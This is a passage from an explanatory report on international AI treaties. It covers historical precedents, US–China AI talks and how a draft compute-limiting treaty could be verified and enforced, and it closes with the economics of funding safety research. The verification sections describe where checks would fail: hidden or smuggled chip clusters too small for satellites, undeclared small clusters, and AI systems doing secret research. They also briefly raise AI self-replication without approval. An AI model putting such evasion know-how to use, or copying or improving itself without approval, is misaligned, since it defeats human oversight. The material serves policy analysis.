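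A country may also be able to leave a treaty. The Vienna Convention lets it leave as the treaty provides, or whenever all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a country can't leave on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, under strict conditions. Finke thinks members of an AI agreement might meet those conditions if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking them.

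Exit clauses make it easier for governments to join a treaty, but if a member can leave with too little notice, the others could fall behind before they had time to respond. For a cap on training compute, Finke suggests four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

### Four treaties on other dangers

| Treaty | Signed; in force | Members | Who checks | Result |
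|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | 1987; 1989 | 198, including the European Union | Members report their own production and trade | Members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968; 1970 | About 190 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
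| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993; 1997 | 193 | A dedicated organisation in The Hague inspects stockpiles and industrial plants | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972; 1975 | Nearly 190 | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

Private actors played a large part in the Montreal Protocol. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. It hoped to sell substitutes, and a treaty, unlike an American law, would also restrict its foreign competitors.

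The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting to them too, so a country outside the treaty lost more of its market with every country that joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade limits changed countries' incentives, because once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. This resembles the assurance game. Members also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs.

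An AI treaty could limit trade in the same way using chips, which few companies can make. But CFCs were a small part of any economy, and industry could soon replace them, whereas many governments expect advanced AI to be a major source of growth and military power. Trade limits would have to be very damaging to outweigh those expected gains.

In 2018, government scientists in the United States reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam factories in China that admitted to using the chemical. After Chinese authorities cracked down, emissions fell. The campaigners could find the factories, but they needed the Chinese state to enforce the ban.

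The NPT is a less equal bargain. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and accepted IAEA inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Finke notes that governments had never before voluntarily given an international body this much control, and attributes their willingness to how strongly they feared nuclear war.

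President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, which is a good result, though it is partly due to American promises to defend allies. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke points out that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept building bombs.

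Scientists helped by talking when their governments found it difficult. The Pugwash conferences, first held in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons as private individuals. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to say how much difference they made to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the American and Soviet governments both had their own reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

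The Chemical Weapons Convention needed cooperation from companies, because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products. The American chemical industry's trade association helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets. When senators hesitated over ratification in 1997, the association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

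Scientists also contributed to the Biological Weapons Convention. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among those who urged the American government to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon did in 1969. The treaty followed three years later, but it did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

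The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Even Meselson, who had no right of access to check, found this explanation plausible in the 1980s. He and his colleagues could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they showed in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the anthrax had come from the military site.

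Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft. The government argued that inspections would expose trade secrets without catching cheats. American drug companies had also lobbied against intrusive visits, which shows that industry can help block a treaty as well as help pass one.

### What governments have agreed about AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. China did not take part in the negotiations. Parties to the treaty must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can choose how to apply this to private companies, and the treaty excludes national defence. Parties must also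 consider whether to ban or suspend some uses of AI, but each decides for itself whether to do so.

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. It could help people whose governments use algorithms to make judgments about them, but it would do little about a race between frontier developers.

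The United Nations has reached more countries with weaker commitments. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI without a vote. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help governments agree on the facts, but the Assembly can only recommend how governments respond to them.

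The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every member country. In 2004 it ordered all of them to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could do something similar for dangerous AI models, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

The most important negotiations are probably those between the United States and China. Their officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. That November, Presidents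 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks begun in Geneva lapsed after the US presidency changed hands, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. In September they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two governments described these plans in similar terms, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) observes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's summary doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue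 amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each country would tell the other.

If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, a channel like this could help keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the American government can warn China only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The FRONTIER Act would suit a hotline much better than California's law, because reports under California's law go to the state and its usual 15-day deadline is too slow.

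Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

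Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. The same article asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

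An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But someone would have to show that Trump and Xi had made a clear commitment and meant it to be binding, and a minister's television interview is poor evidence of either.

On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

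| Agreement | Form | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Signatories that ratify it, once it is in force |
| UN resolutions, scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Recommendations and discussion | No government |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Summit outcomes that each government announced separately | Apparently neither country |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A spoken understanding, as Bessent described it | Probably neither country |
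| "Joint guardrails" | A stated intention | Neither country |

### Whether rivals can agree

Sceptics can point out that the summits have not slowed the competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the summit would not change America's decision to compete strategically with China. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in the same newspaper.

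Trump's officials also reject much of what a treaty would involve. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though he added that some bad elements needed watching. That view gives him little reason to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

Rivals have signed treaties before, so low trust is a weaker objection than it sounds. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba. By the following August they had signed a memorandum setting up a hotline and, with Britain, a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty didn't cover those tests. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed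 a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

These treaties worked partly because each side could check on the other or had little to gain by cheating. When neither is true, a country may cheat, as the Soviet biological programme showed. A realistic AI agreement might therefore start with what the two countries can already check and leave the rest for later.

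The value of a lead is a harder obstacle to an agreement. In Avcioglu (2026), *US can hold AI talks with China*, Bessent says the United States could have these talks because "we are in the lead". Finke puts the gap between the two countries' best models at about seven months. The United States would lose its lead if it alone stopped for that long. It would keep the lead if both countries stopped, but China would then have to accept staying behind for as long as the agreement lasted. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it may well refuse.

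In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union objected to the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. An American lead in AI may similarly make China less willing to sign an agreement, even if it makes the United States more willing to negotiate one.

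This applies mainly to agreements that would freeze the race. An incident channel or a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would do little to weaken either country's position, which is probably why the talks have got furthest on such subjects. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a Chinese expert calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on shared risks, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises.

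The two governments can cooperate on some risks without agreeing on all of them. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, and the same Chinese expert worries about such groups gaining the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and strengthened it in 1990 as the evidence improved.

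But the comparison with nuclear weapons probably makes agreement look too easy. By 1963 everyone knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas no AI system has caused a comparable disaster. Nuclear weapons also earned nobody a profit. Finke assumes that governments would take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures in both countries. The signatures are good evidence of what those people think, but they don't show that Trump or Xi agrees.

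Summit declarations are also a poor guide to what governments will do next. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated them in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

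American domestic law might improve the chances of a deal. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. A government can't credibly promise another country that its developers will stop if it has no way to make them.

People outside government can help bring about an agreement, as they did in the Cold War. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed limits on missile defences, but five years later his government signed a treaty imposing them. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who had discussed the matter with Americans, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, helped change their leaders' minds.

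The closest equivalent for AI may be the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, after the official channel had lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical cooperation can coexist with competition. Xiao is deputy director of a Tsinghua University centre that has held unofficial talks on military AI with Brookings since 2019, years before the two governments first met in Geneva.

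## How an AI treaty would be checked and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. It is easier for an outsider to detect the training of a frontier model than to tell whether a human or an algorithm approved a military strike. Training takes thousands of expensive chips and as much electricity as a town, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on these being hard to hide.

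Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. They think that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, so they want to postpone it, perhaps for decades. They concede that governments lack the political will to sign such a treaty. The draft is still a good test case, because it gives enough numbers for readers to work out where the checks would fail.

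### What the draft would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the draft limits training compute rather than capabilities.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
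| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed if the developer hands over its code and data for review, uses only approved techniques, and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |

The proposed ban starts at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which American laws begin to impose duties. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, including China's DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using these models, since many are free to download and no government could recall every copy. The 10^23 limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

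The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility, though its owner could still use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. On the draft's assumptions, the owner of an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the approval rule's threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

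Article V gives countries 120 days to declare and consolidate all these clusters. An appendix sets a slower, more believable timetable. It puts clusters above 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help developers spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Researchers could still build specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis.

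Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they sketch six stages. In the first, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most powerful systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September would fit the second stage, but the two governments haven't agreed to exchange lists of their systems.

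### Declaring the chips and confirming the declarations

Checking a treaty starts with a list of who owns which chips and where they are. Companies can declare their own data centres, and they already publicise many of the largest. But Scher and colleagues argue that some owners would refuse to report voluntarily and that rival governments wouldn't trust the ones who did. Getting every owner to report requires a law with penalties for leaving chips off the list.

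Governments can test the list against sales records. Chipmakers and server companies know what they sold and to whom, and a government can order them to hand over the details. Foreign inspectors could check samples instead of seeing every sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a private research group, Epoch AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had more trouble locating the chips, and its catalogue of frontier data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounted for 15 per cent of them.

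Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment and power lines are visible from above. Anyone can buy satellite images, so this step doesn't need an intelligence agency. But an aluminium smelter can use as much electricity as a data centre, so someone may have to go inside to check that it hasn't been converted into one. A company can let inspectors in voluntarily, but if it refuses, only a state can get a warrant. Foreign inspectors also need the host government's consent.

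Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but points out that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. These firms could log every chip from the factory to the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a further method, in which a seller requires customers to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice to prove that they still have them. But stopping a smuggled shipment takes customs officers, and only a government can close a factory whose owner refuses to allow tracking.

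### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre could still train a banned model, so inspectors also need to know what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts the possible methods into those built into the chip, those that observe it from outside, and those that rely on people.

Training a large AI model requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running one does. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the chips can run existing models but can't easily train large new ones, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors can also compare a site's power use and network traffic with the work its operator declared, and rerun part of that work to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a data centre's clusters connect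 to the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust each chip.

Companies can do much of this checking themselves. Chipmakers could add features that report or limit how customers use a chip. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can ask whether a customer's declared use fits its business, and auditors could check how much computing power each customer received. These measures would help catch a start-up that lied to its provider, but they would do little about a government that controlled the provider. A rival government would therefore want its own inspectors on site.

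### Looking for hidden sites

The declarations and the monitoring will not reveal a secret site. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. On the draft's assumptions, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of a treaty to fail. Monitoring works about as well for a small declared cluster as for a large one, and factories can track each new chip even if a cheat needs only a few. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, because they look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. If governments tracked all new chips properly, they would need to search only for chips made before the treaty began, but there are millions of those.

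The search depends heavily on state powers. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit informants. Whistleblowers can also talk to journalists and researchers, but only governments can grant them asylum, and the draft treaty would require member countries to do so.

A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Each inspection would need approval from the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Under the current draft, either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory.

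The draft treaty lets a suspected country refuse an inspection, which looks like a serious mistake. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no such right, although no member has ever used its procedure for inspecting a suspected country (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The draft lets the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with access to everything the treaty's technical body learns. That might be enough for one to accuse the other of cheating, but it wouldn't force the accused country to admit inspectors.

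### Why a fixed limit weakens

A treaty's compute threshold, like those in national laws, would allow more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, it has fallen by a factor of 27, so a legal run of 10^26 operations produces a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^27 operations when the treaty began. To keep the original limit on capability, governments would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

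The clusters that inspectors need to find shrink at the same rate. A job that needed 10,000 H100s would need only 370, which would use about 0.4 megawatts, far less than satellites can reliably detect. In the table, the times in the second column and the satellite ratings come from Scher and colleagues, and the third column divides those times by 27.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to train an equally capable model three years later | Usefulness of satellites in finding it |
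|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 6 minutes | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1 hour | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | 4 days | None |
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days | None |

The draft treaty exempts someone who owns 16 chips from monitoring because a banned training run would take them two years. But three years later, the same person could train an equally capable model in less than a month.

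Threefold is near the bottom of the range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, the gain over three years would be 216,000-fold, and no compute threshold could remain effective for long. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own.

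There is also evidence that a cap would slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement came from the growth of compute itself, because some techniques pay off only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing, but notes that researchers might get better at using small runs if the constraint lasted. Progress under a cap may well be slower than the threefold rate, but nobody has observed it, and a treaty that assumed a slower rate would fail if that assumption was wrong.

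### Why research is harder to check than compute

If governments want a threshold to last, they probably have to restrict the research that erodes it. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, listed 28 ways they might check this. He left open which research to ban, which is a difficult question because a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one.

AI research can leave little physical trace. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft leaves clusters twice that size undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

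Many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its ideas at scale. Most large clusters would be monitored, and inspectors could review the code for each training run and look for unfamiliar methods. These checks wouldn't stop the team from discovering something, but they would make the discovery harder to use.

Governments would also have fairly few people to watch. Scher thinks plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. Governments could interview them, track where they work, and reward whistleblowers. America's financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 under a similar scheme. A criminal ban would deter most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that it would reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative.

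Companies could run some of these checks, for example by having an AI system screen their code and report only suspected violations. But only a state can search a home or imprison someone for banned research.

Watching researchers becomes much less useful if AI can do the research. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving no scientists to interview and few people who might reveal it. Scher expects AI systems to do a large part of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. When he and his colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to be a problem. That assumption already looks doubtful given Amodei's claim that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, though writing code is only part of research.

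Barnett gives a related reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, so once it exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

### What happens to cheats and outsiders

The draft would put pressure on countries that stay out mainly by denying them chips. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines, even to other members, would need the council's consent, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. If this wasn't enough, members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

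Even without a treaty, Nvidia could refuse to sell AI chips to a country, but a competitor might take the order. A government can forbid all its companies to sell to that country and prosecute those that do. Methods for enforcing today's export controls would also be useful for a treaty, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using the controls to test these methods.

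Export controls work slowly, because the chips a country already has may last several years. They would be most effective against countries with no chip industry and less effective against China, which already makes some AI chips.

If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets or refuse its officials visas. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression, but a country outside the treaty might well regard a strike on its data centre as an act of war. The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether a country may use force before an armed attack.

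These threats are least convincing against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both have nuclear weapons, and each could veto any penalty the council proposed. If either cheated, it would mainly lose the other's restraint. In the repeated game between companies A and B, the threat of that loss was enough to prevent cheating only if the victim noticed quickly, and a 12-day run leaves very little time to notice.

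### When the agreement ends

A treaty to limit AI needs a way to decide when the limits are no longer necessary. Finke surveyed eight agreements, including arms treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none defined when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Most deal mainly with how a dissatisfied member may leave.

He compares several conditions for relaxing a cap on compute. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is a much better guide to the danger, but governments may disagree about how much is enough. They could also wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits might stage one, and a few years without accidents under restricted models wouldn't show that more powerful models were safe.

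Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty, during which a new organisation would work out conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits only after alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over several years. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Either the United States or China could veto a change, so one could keep the limits in place long after the other thought they were pointless.

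Finke's plan has the opposite problem, because a government that wanted to race could refuse every set of conditions, oppose the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. He suggests letting a smaller group of parties decide, which would help if that government wasn't in the group. His plan also assumes a cap on compute without a ban on research. If algorithms improved threefold a year throughout the term, developers would be 243 times as efficient when the cap ended, and could make a very large jump in capability at once.

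Governments will probably prefer Finke's version because they would give up less under it. The draft would make it much harder to leave early. It requires 12 months' notice, while Finke suggests four, and the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A country that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but they left these out of the draft.

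### Three objections

The checks would be very intrusive. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices where phones aren't allowed, and lie detectors, which he admits may be unreliable. He also warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. As a partial solution, he proposes automating as many checks as possible, so that a person sees the material only when software finds a likely violation.

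Scher and colleagues respond to the risk of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence, possibly a handful of people at one company, could gain unrivalled power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't would see the treaty as a permanent system for watching scientists to prevent something that isn't imminent.

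Sceptics also doubt that anyone could rule out a secret government programme. Scher and colleagues answer that a large project needs many chips and many people, any of whom might reveal it, and that people who know why the treaty exists may be afraid of what they are building. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The draft allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. That could work if both governments trusted the equipment, but each would have good reason to suspect the other of tampering with it. Scher is still unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban on research.

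The draft also concentrates power in Washington and Beijing. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can work without these two countries, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members later. Other countries would get access to chips and, if the treaty worked, protection from a danger they can't stop alone. This may persuade them to join without making the arrangement fair.

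### What does not exist yet

Governments could check compliance now with inspectors, cameras, satellites and sales records. Chips that report their own activity and resist tampering by a skilled government still have to be developed. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that this would take two to five years, and had seen no significant progress by 2025. They think adding such features to existing chips could take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

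Some of the software checks are also missing. Inspectors have no reliable way to confirm which data a developer used to train a model, or to prove that a model is incapable of AI research. They may never be able to confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, since even the largest open models would fit on a portable drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that the highest level of assurance for AI audits, meant to catch deliberate deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

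If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch off the chips and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. This needs no new technology, but it would also shut down the AI services that people already use.

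## Why large safety research programmes may need public money

Some of the equipment needed for an AI treaty has no obvious private customer. A chip that reported its activity to foreign inspectors would be worth little to a cloud provider, whose clients might pay extra to avoid it. A company that spent years developing such a chip without a government contract could easily lose its money, even if the chip would be very useful to everyone else.

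Much AI safety research has the same problem, which economists described long before language models existed. Their argument for public funding is good, but it applies to only some of this research.

### Research that a company can't keep to itself

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies fund less basic research than would be best for society. A company decides whether to pay for research by what it expects to earn from it, but other people get much of the benefit of a basic discovery.

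Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that companies invest too little in research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken a company's incentive to succeed. A company also can't keep all the benefit of an idea, because using it tends to reveal it, and employees who know it change jobs. Once the idea exists, more people can use it at almost no cost, so society gains most if it is free, but then the inventor earns nothing from it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, because its main use is in further research.

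Knowledge is also awkward to sell. If a start-up offers a developer a method for detecting deception in its models, the developer can't tell what the method is worth until it has seen how the method works. By then, the developer may not need to pay.

Risk matters less for today's largest technology companies. Arrow pointed out that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer, and Google can lose $100 million on a failed idea without much trouble. The argument for public money therefore depends mostly on how much of the benefit from its research a company can keep.

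Suppose a safety result would cost $100 million to produce and would be worth $1 billion to the world. A company that could keep 5 per cent of the benefit would gain $50 million, so it would not fund the research. A country that received 25 per cent would gain $250 million, so it would. But a company that could keep 20 per cent would gain $200 million, so it would also fund the research itself, and government funding would mostly save its shareholders $100 million.

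Companies can keep much of the benefit of safety research when customers want the result. A model that invents fewer facts or resists malicious instructions is easier to sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human preferences, which they hoped would help people control such systems. It later became one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI earned a lot from the technique even though its rivals could use it too.

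Companies can keep much less of the benefit of safety research when the result mainly protects strangers or concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A company may even prefer not to know some results. For example, it could reasonably expect to lose money from a study that might show its best-selling model is too dangerous to sell.

Public money can also be worthwhile for research that a company would fund itself. Suppose the company in the example can keep its 20 per cent, or $200 million, only by hiding the method from competitors, and that this secrecy cuts the method's value to the world from $1 billion to $400 million. The company would still fund the research, and the world would be $300 million better off after the cost of the research. If a government funded the research and published the method, the world would be $900 million better off.

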